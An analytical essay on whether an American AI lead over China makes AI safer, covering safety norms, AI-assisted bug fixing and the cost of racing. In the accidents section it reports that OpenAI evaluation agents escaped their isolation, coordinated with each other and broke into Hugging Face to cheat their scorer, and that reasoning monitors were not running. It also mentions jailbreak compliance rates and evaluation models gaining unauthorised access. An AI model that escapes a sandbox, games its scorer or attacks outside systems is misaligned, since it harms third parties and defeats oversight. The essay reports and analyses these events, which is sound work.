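The channel might be useful after an accident. Earlier that month, Chen reports, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. If a model did this to a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack, though it wouldn't prevent the break-in.

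While agreeing to this, the American government was also arguing against international rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his summit with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A week after the deal, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

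The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails". Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, jacquesthibs notes, and neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An officer who approved every strike a machine recommended without reading the recommendation would seem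 to satisfy Bessent's wording. A stricter rule that gave the officer enough time and information to refuse could make accidents less likely and stop two automated forces from escalating a clash by themselves.

None of this refutes Anthropic's claim, which is only that talks go best under a large lead. Perhaps a two-year lead would have brought inspections instead of a hotline. But Chinese reluctance does not seem to have been the main obstacle in 2026. China quickly accepted the American proposal for a channel, while Trump spoke against going further. Still, Xi's remarks about human control were easy to make, and they are no evidence that he would let foreign evaluators into Chinese laboratories.

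A lead is also hard to use as leverage. One of Xi's main requests in September was for looser controls on American chips, according to Roytburg. If the United States had sold China better chips in return for safety commitments, it would have shortened the lead that gave it leverage. Instead, it tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

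Some agreements may need no leverage. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing its models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Each still has a reason not to report failures, because the reporting country bears the burden and may reveal a weakness to attackers, while everyone shares the benefit. A longer American lead would not obviously solve this problem of trust and reciprocity.

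The harder test would be a rule that requires both countries to give something up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that governments start with commitments every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts. How much a lead would help with the other steps is still guesswork.

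### Leading by example

A leader can also try to spread norms by following them itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

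Amodei does not mean by this that a company should hurry to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. He also admits to a tension in the strategy, since the leading company's example has more influence, but its lead speeds up the whole field. Racing would make the example worse, because a company that cut a month of testing to lead would teach its competitors to cut testing.

The recruitment story is Amodei's account of his company's influence, and outsiders can't easily check it. The spread of safety frameworks is easier to trace. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason they did so, since the British government had asked leading companies for their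 safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI had the strongest model available at the time, GPT-4, so if this was a race to the top, a company that was behind started it. Amodei thinks the strategy also works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

A newer case may be embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a company's AI from inside with access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed to them in autumn 2026 and has begun working with them. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. The Star reported in early October that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord, which appears to be the same one. Anthropic may have influenced it, but so may the wider public argument about AI risk that September. The evidence of Anthropic's influence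 would be stronger if its competitors gave evaluators the same access.

Bad practice can spread too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but the clause still lets a careless competitor affect how careful OpenAI is. Governments also set examples. The United States is in the lead, and Pete Hegseth told its military that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

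### What Chinese developers have copied

American companies have led in AI for years, so if leading spreads safety norms, Chinese developers should have adopted some. Anthropic cites evidence that they have adopted few. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

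The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. A later independent assessment, in April 2026, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to these weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

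CAISI is an American agency, and Anthropic, which selected these results, competes with the Chinese companies, but a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to attribute to bias. The tests mainly measure safeguards against misuse, so they do not show that Chinese models are more prone to accidents or misalignment.

The results suggest that it matters who leads. If DeepSeek had made the world's most capable model in 2025, anyone who knew a common jailbreak could have got it to help with nearly any malicious request. But the results also count against the idea that a lead spreads norms. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies used distillation to copy the capabilities of American models, and the test results suggest that the safeguards did not come with them. This isn't very surprising, since a company saves money by copying capabilities but has to spend more to add safeguards. The race to the top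 may also depend on companies competing for the same researchers. Many researchers choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, but probably few choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Chinese companies might have weaker safeguards because they are behind rather than because they are Chinese. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. Chinese developers are short of chips and might do less safety testing for that reason. If so, an American company that fell behind might also cut its safeguards, and a Chinese company in the lead might be more careful than Chinese companies are now. China has not led at the frontier, so comparing the countries can't separate the two explanations. Comparing leading and trailing companies within each country would tell us more. It would also help to know the trend, because 3 companies out of 13 would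 look more encouraging if the number had been zero a year earlier.

### The leader has to go first

Good norms could reduce all five kinds of risk. But whichever way they spread, the leader has to adopt them first, and each of them costs it something:

| Risk | A norm that could help | What it would cost the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers test safeguards against jailbreaks before release | Delay when a model fails |
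| Adversary aggression | A person with time to refuse decides on any major military operation | Some speed in battle |
| Accident | Companies and governments report serious incidents quickly | Embarrassment, and perhaps a clue for attackers |
| Misalignment | Outside evaluators work inside companies, and developers limit AI that improves itself | Secrecy, and the work most likely to extend its lead |
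| Emergent interaction | Rival militaries and firms agree on when to pause systems that are reacting to each other | The risk that a rival ignores the pause |

Most of these sacrifices involve speed or secrecy, which a country in a race is least willing to give up. Anthropic itself warns that in a close race, companies may skip prudent safety measures and governments may avoid passing rules for fear of falling behind. It concludes that the United States needs a longer lead. Chen notes that in September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both spoke of "guardrails" but weighed them against the need to stay ahead of China.

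They may be overestimating how much safety rules would hurt a country in the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". This is plausible for risk assessments and audits, and if true, even a government determined to win has little reason to put them off. It is less plausible for Amodei's latest proposals, which include a speed limit meant to slow companies down and prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

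A government that wants to be safely ahead before it adopts burdensome rules should say how far ahead is enough. While it leads by only a few months, it can say its lead is too small for such rules, and it may feel little pressure to adopt them once the lead reaches two years. Anthropic hopes for a lead of about two years by 2028, but it expects transformative AI to have arrived by then. If a government waited for such a lead, its rules could come too late for the systems that most need them.

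## Defensive advantage: using the best AI against attackers

The defensive-advantage argument is that a lead of a few months can be long enough to repair a lot of software, even if it may be too short to spread rules around the world. A developer builds an AI with a dangerous new ability, such as finding security flaws that experts have missed, and gives it to defenders first. They fix the flaws, so attackers who later get an equally good AI find much less to attack. These repairs also protect against criminals nobody has identified, who can't be deterred by a threat of retaliation.

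Whether this works is largely a matter of timing:

margin = head start − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

The head start is the time between defenders getting the new capability and attackers getting it. Attackers can use a flaw until the fix is running on the machine they want to break into, so defenders have to find the flaw, write the fix and install it within the head start. If they take longer, attackers will have the new tool while the old flaws are still open.

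### Claude Mythos and the bugs in Firefox

The best evidence for the argument comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 large partners, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than putting the model on general sale.

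The clearest results come from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla was not part of Glasswing but got access to Mythos through an existing relationship with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos found 271 of these in a single release and roughly 40 more that Mozilla fixed in other releases.

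Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. This figure doesn't measure averted attacks, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's several layers of protection, and Mozilla generally doesn't check whether anyone could exploit a particular bug in practice.

A browser is close to the ideal case for defenders because one organisation controls the code, employs engineers to repair it and can send updates straight to users. Suppose defenders have a six-month head start, which fits Anthropic's estimate of the American lead over China. If Mozilla needs six weeks to find and fix a batch of flaws, and most users install the update within another four weeks, those users have the fixes about 16 weeks before attackers catch up.

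Much of the world's software is not maintained by an organization like Mozilla. By 22 May, Anthropic had run Mythos on 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and found 23,019 possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 91%. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws.

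That was 45 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. At the same pace, maintainers would fix about 390 flaws in six months, or a quarter of those already reported to them. The pace may have risen, since some reports were probably only days old in May. Some reports were also duplicates, which is why Anthropic (2026) lowered several totals on its public dashboard in November. But a shortage of people limited the work, and Anthropic blamed it for the number of unchecked findings. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic expected that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months.

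### When more effort on both sides favours defence

Attackers will eventually have tools like Mythos too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe concluded that when both sides keep investing more in some kinds of conflict, including attacks on software flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Ground invasions follow the same pattern. When two armies are small, most of a long border is unguarded, so enlarging both helps the invader. This changes once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

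A calculation much simpler than theirs gives the idea for software. A program has 100 flaws. Each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability, and defenders fix everything they find. An attacker can then use only the flaws that defenders missed:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
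| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As tools improve on both sides, the risk rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so the program doesn't become reasonably safe until defenders have found nearly all of them. Mozilla argues that Firefox has a finite number of defects and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. New code brings new flaws, so Mozilla also plans to scan each change as its programmers make it.

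The table overstates the defenders' advantage because it assumes that they fix every flaw they find. Suppose defenders have far better AI than attackers and find 99 of the 100 flaws, but fix only a quarter of those. If attackers find half of the 100, about 38 of the flaws they find will still be unfixed, so the better AI does little to protect the defenders.

### Proofs that a flaw is not there

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way, could free defenders from having to find flaws one by one. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). In the process, Claude found bugs that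 had gone unnoticed for years.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof an AI writes and rejects invalid ones, so the AI has to try again. Because nobody has to trust the AI, writing proofs is an unusually good use for a system that sometimes makes things up.

A proof also holds when attackers get a better model, because the flaws it rules out aren't there to exploit. So far, though, the proofs show only that programs will finish without a crash or a memory error. A hospital system could meet that standard and still show one patient's records to another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of the computer.

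### The PHP flaws

The argument got a less comfortable test in October 2026, after researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. An audit had found one of them in 2024, but Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the small team responsible could not agree on a fix. Every option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

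AI supplied the missing knowledge of how to attack PHP. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif audited PHP in 2026 through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme and produced a working attack. In *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026), the BBC's Joe Tidy says that the people who had worried in 2024 were right, but that without AI they lacked the skill to work out how an attack could succeed.

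PHP's maintainers planned to publish fixes on 21 October, after giving them privately to the biggest web hosts, but details leaked the day before (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Sites without early access were therefore exposed to attack before they had a fix to install.

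Installing the fix took longer, as many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all. In *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), the security researcher Joviane Jardim estimates that about half of PHP sites run versions too old to get a fix. Jardim also points out that attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what has changed. Publishing a fix therefore also helps attackers target sites that haven't installed it.

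The feared wave of mass break-ins did not come. By 22 October attackers had made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits this partly to the private early fixes and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Six days after the officials' reassurance, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network with ties to the US government. In November another flaw reopened the same route, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). People in the industry still disagree about how serious the episode was, and *PHP2Shell postmortem*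 (Irei, 2026) asks whether it was an emergency or mass hysteria.

Whether the AI audit helped or hurt defenders depends on how the earliest attackers learned of the flaws. Whittaker suggests that they either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws themselves, the audit came just in time, because otherwise only the attackers would have known about them. If they stole the details, the audit gave them an attack they might not have developed for another year.

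### Why biology is different

Software is unusually favourable to defenders because they own the code, can attack a copy of it without hurting anyone, and can send a repair to a million machines for almost nothing. They have none of these advantages when defending the human body.

In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and then people had to manufacture and administer the doses. The virus had been spreading by itself all year. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days of the 11 months to authorisation, because the design step was already fast.

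Better AI might also shorten trials or improve factories, which would help more. But defenders would still have trouble using a head start. Mozilla could search its own code for flaws before any attacker did, but a health ministry can't vaccinate people against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. The number of possible pathogens is also enormous, so there is no obvious reason to expect the later stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which defenders have covered every possible attack.

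Some defences avoid this problem. Better ventilation works against airborne diseases that nobody has identified, and companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. Neither requires a country to have the strongest AI before its enemies do. A government that worries mainly about engineered pandemics would probably do better to fund these defences and keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them than to reach the next model sooner.

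### Building the attacker's tool

Attackers can copy a capability only after someone has created it, so a developer that advances the frontier gives them more to copy. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so even a well-intentioned company can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it much better at hacking.

Attackers might then steal the model, train their own on its outputs, or wait for somebody to release an open-weight model that is just as good. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is at least several months, but calls this estimate "necessarily uncertain". Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a highly ranked open-weight model, in July, three months after the Glasswing announcement. Its ranking doesn't mean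 it matches Mythos at hacking, but it suggests that an open-weight model that does is unlikely to be several years away.

Anthropic also observes that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, criminals may have to wait longer for access to them, but China's government would not. The October break-ins suggest that its hackers, or hackers close to it, are among the most capable of using such models.

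Faster development can shorten the leader's head start. Suppose followers copy the leader and stay a fixed amount of progress behind it, so that they now take six months to reach its current level. If racing doubles the pace of the whole field, they will take only three months, but a hospital will still take just as long to install an update. Faster development therefore helps the hospital only if the leader pulls further ahead of its followers, or if the better AI saves more time in finding and fixing flaws than the shorter head start takes away.

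People who favour going fast can reasonably reply that somebody would have built the tool anyway. According to Privacy Guides, OpenAI announced its own restricted cyber model within about two weeks of Glasswing. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had reached Mythos's level first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that could help it get further into American infrastructure. That frightening possibility is the best argument for not falling behind.

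Defensive advantage is a weaker argument for going faster. OpenAI followed quickly, which suggests that American defenders might have lost a couple of weeks if Anthropic had held back, provided that OpenAI restricted its model in the same way. A slowdown by all the leading American companies would be riskier, since it could use up the whole lead over China. But Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models, so they would probably slow down too. Nobody knows by how much, so it is unclear how much of their head start defenders would lose.

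### How much speed contributed

Glasswing combined a very capable model with restricted access and money. The restriction gave defenders time to make repairs. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to the public in April, the model would have been just as advanced, but defenders would have had almost no head start. Anthropic kept access restricted for six months before opening its strongest cyber tools in October to a wider group of security professionals, who still had to apply.

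The Firefox figures show some of what the better model added. Fixes had already risen to 60 to 70 a month in February and March, before Mozilla reported any from Mythos. By then, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 security flaws in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). With Mythos, Mozilla fixed more than 300 in a month. But Mozilla had also become much better at using such models. It had built a system that made them test each suspected bug, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla has not published a comparison in which the older model searched the same code with the same system for the same length of time, so we can't tell exactly how much of the increase came from the model and how much from people's work.

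Some of the protection predated all of these models and required no lead over China. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole class of attack, and its logs showed AI models repeatedly trying that route and failing.

Funding matters too, but most of it went to finding flaws, which was already the quickest step. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits could pay for some repairs as well as searches, but maintainers still have to decide whether a patch is safe to ship. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that, after the PHP episode, the PHP Foundation asked companies that rely on the language to pay for its security. With more staff, the maintainers might have fixed the first flaw in 2024, two years before an AI turned it into an attack.

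By the formula, installing a fix a week sooner helps defenders as much as extending the lead by a week, and it doesn't require anyone to skip a safety test. The same is true of a week gained by protecting a model from theft. AI progress also helps defenders, since the proofs would hardly have been feasible with 2024 models, and future models may write and test repairs with little human help. That is a reason to want maintainers to have good AI, but it is a reason to race only if attackers would otherwise get such AI first.

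### Other attackers, including AI itself

The defensive-advantage argument is strongest for cybercriminals and hostile states that attack well-maintained software. It is much weaker for someone with a pathogen, or for a fraudster who can deceive people without breaking into anything, and fixing software vulnerabilities does not stop missiles.

Against hostile states, repairs have an advantage over deterrence because they don't have to threaten anyone. A fix to Linux protects a power company in Chengdu as well as one in Ohio. But the tool that finds the flaws can still seem threatening. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos to an automatic Gatling gun facing a country "still sharpening our swords". A government can claim to be defending people with such a tool only if it discloses the flaws it finds. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep some of them secret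 and use them, which would leave its own citizens exposed to anyone else who discovered them.

It is harder to say whether trusted AI could defend against misaligned AI. Amodei thinks well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against AI that someone else has built carelessly. Such a system might detect a misaligned AI copying itself between data centres, or fix the flaws that AI was about to exploit. Fixing flaws in advance would also help, since a misaligned system spreading across the internet would rely on many of the same weaknesses that criminals exploit.

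Using AI for defence assumes that the defending AI is aligned, which is much of what the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. If developers can't tell whether a system shares their goals, they can't tell whether it will stop an attack or help it. If the defender and attacker were trained similarly, they may share the same fault. The defender also has to be nearly as capable as the attacker, or have enough of a head start to make up the difference, and that could fail if the most capable system in the world is the misaligned one.

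Machine-checked proofs partly remove the need to trust the AI that wrote them, because the checker rejects a bad proof whatever the AI's motives. People could therefore use even a suspect AI to harden software, provided they specified the right property to prove. Verified software would significantly hinder an AI trying to break into other people's computers. It would do much less to stop an AI that already had legitimate access, as one working inside the company that built it usually does.

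## Accidents and misalignment: whether a lead buys time for safety

An AI that goes wrong inside the company that built it can do the same damage whether the nearest foreign rival is a week or two years behind. Threatening Beijing would not fix the AI, and neither would building the next model first. Good rules would help only if the developer followed them, and a defensive AI from the same training might have the same fault. Therefore, none of the four arguments for racing directly addresses accidents or misalignment.

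Supporters of speed also argue that a lead can reduce the risk of accidents and misalignment by giving the leader time to work on safety later. They reason that a developer with a rival close behind can't stop to check its systems without risking its lead, while one that is well ahead can. Anthropic's warning about a close race with China rests on the same reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

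In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task without access to the internet or the other agents. Although no human had directed them to, agents escaped this isolation, compromised parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

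Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. They looked for a way to fool the program scoring them instead of giving up, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in. None of this work raised their scores, because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

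The incident involved both an accident and misalignment. Setting impossible tasks was a mistake, and the agents pursued a goal nobody intended when they broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test.

OpenAI already had software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it was not running that software on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had found cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant those earlier signs were. They tightened security, rebuilt the affected system and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI noticed the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly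 disclosed the attack.

Neither report says that OpenAI left the monitor off to keep up with competitors, so the incident doesn't prove that racing causes accidents. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's investigation, and a company is unlikely to disclose that it was rushing. Still, the missing precautions were fairly ordinary. OpenAI needed to run an existing monitor on more of its experiments and make sure warnings reached the people in charge. That takes computing power and staff time, which a company also needs to get ahead. A longer American lead over China would not have prevented the attack.

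### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Suppose a company skips four months of safety work and so gets three months further ahead of its rival. It then stops and spends all three months on safety. By the time the rival catches up, the company has done one month less safety work than if it had never hurried. If a month of safety work is worth the same whenever someone does it, racing for the sake of safety pays only if

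share of the gained lead spent on safety × months of lead gained > months of safety work skipped.

Only the months that racing adds to a country's lead count in favor of racing. A country that is already six months ahead can spend those six months on safety without going faster.

Skipping safety work also seems unlikely to add more time to a lead than the work would have taken. If tests delay a model by four months, skipping them brings the model forward by four months at most. The lead grows by that much if the rival carries on as before, and by less if the rival copies the model or cuts its own tests in response. A company might do better by moving safety researchers and their chips to other work, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much time that would gain for the safety work given up. It could certainly do better by raising money for more chips, but that doesn't require dropping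 any precautions, so it would be competing rather than racing.

A supporter of racing can reply that safety work is worth more later, when researchers have stronger models to study. If a later month is worth two earlier ones, the example changes:

| Lead gained | Share spent on safety | Value of a later month | Safety work skipped | Balance, in earlier months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | All | 1 earlier month | 4 months | −1 |
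| 6 months | Half | 1 earlier month | 4 months | −1 |
| 3 months | All | 2 earlier months | 4 months | +2 |
| 3 months | Half | 2 earlier months | 4 months | −1 |

So the argument can work, but only if the exchange rate is good and the leader actually stops. The table also leaves out anything that goes wrong before then. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that plans to be careful just before the end of the race may therefore have an accident earlier.

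### Evidence that competition reduces caution

Miles Brundage observed in his 2025 essay on the AGI race that companies were giving outside evaluators less time to test their models. This is some evidence that competition weakens safety testing, although better tools may let evaluators do more in a week than they used to. A clause in OpenAI's safety framework makes the link to competition explicit by letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful.

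A newer example comes from Anthropic, which has tried to be more careful than its competitors. In November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company should have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He wants a law to set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will wait 14 days until there is such a law (figures quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

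The gap of 46 to 76 days per model roughly indicates how much caution one company will give up while its competitors are free to go ahead. The estimate is rough because Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Still, the gap suggests that binding all companies at once would gain more time than another month or two of lead.

### How much lead there is to spend

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that America led China by "at least several months" and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei gave narrower figures in November, saying that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

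A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about twice the present one and could allow a lot of safety work. Anthropic would reach it mainly through controls that slow China down. These don't require any American company to skip a test. This is a fairly good argument for slowing a rival down, if the controls work and do not provoke something worse, but it gives American developers no reason to hurry.

The gaps of a few months between American companies may matter more than the country's lead over China. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and stops for six, OpenAI passes it halfway through, even if China is two years behind. No company can therefore use the national lead to slow down on its own. Unless the leading American companies slow down together, each has at most a few months.

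Two companies have recently slowed down anyway. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

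These delays count against the idea that only a company with a comfortable lead will be careful, because both companies had a close competitor when they slowed down. OpenAI was reacting to a serious public failure. Such a failure may do more than a long lead to make a company cautious, but nobody would choose to rely on failures to produce caution.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much such a delay sets a company back. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to the later stages of training anyway. Investors did not seem to think the company had given up much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

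### What a month is worth in 2026

A faster field shortens the time a leader has for safety work, just as it shortens the time defenders have to repair software.

The most striking evidence of a speed-up is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after only the first stage of training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, using a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

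If everything in AI had sped up by the same factor, in China as well as in America, a gap that used to represent six months would now represent less than four weeks. That is probably too pessimistic, because the figures come from a single company and a given fall in loss does not translate into a fixed gain in a finished model's capabilities. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research took effect at once. If so, much of the recent drop is catching up and won't continue at the same rate.

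METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a less dramatic estimate for Anthropic. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI assistance. METR warns that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means competition also limits what the public can learn about how fast AI is advancing.

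Whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on what caused the doubling. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that each company had a single jump, with OpenAI's models beginning to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI coding agents were too weak to explain the earlier jump, so the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning might explain both. If so, progress may settle at its new pace. But if AI is increasingly building its successors, the pace may keep rising, and each month of lead may be worth less than the one before.

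How much safety work the leader can do in a shorter lead depends on whether safety research has sped up too. If AI makes capabilities and safety research both twice as fast, the leader can do as much safety work in three months as it used to do in six. But AI might help much more with writing code than with judging whether a model is trustworthy. The leader would then have half as long to do safety work that takes as long as before, on models that change twice as fast.

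### Waiting for stronger models to study

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into how AI can go wrong.

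If so, a month of safety research is worth much more in 2026 than it was in 2023, and a company that hurried through the early years did not lose much. Amodei is probably right about some kinds of research, because in 2023 nobody could have watched hundreds of capable agents organise an attack and debate whether it was ethical.

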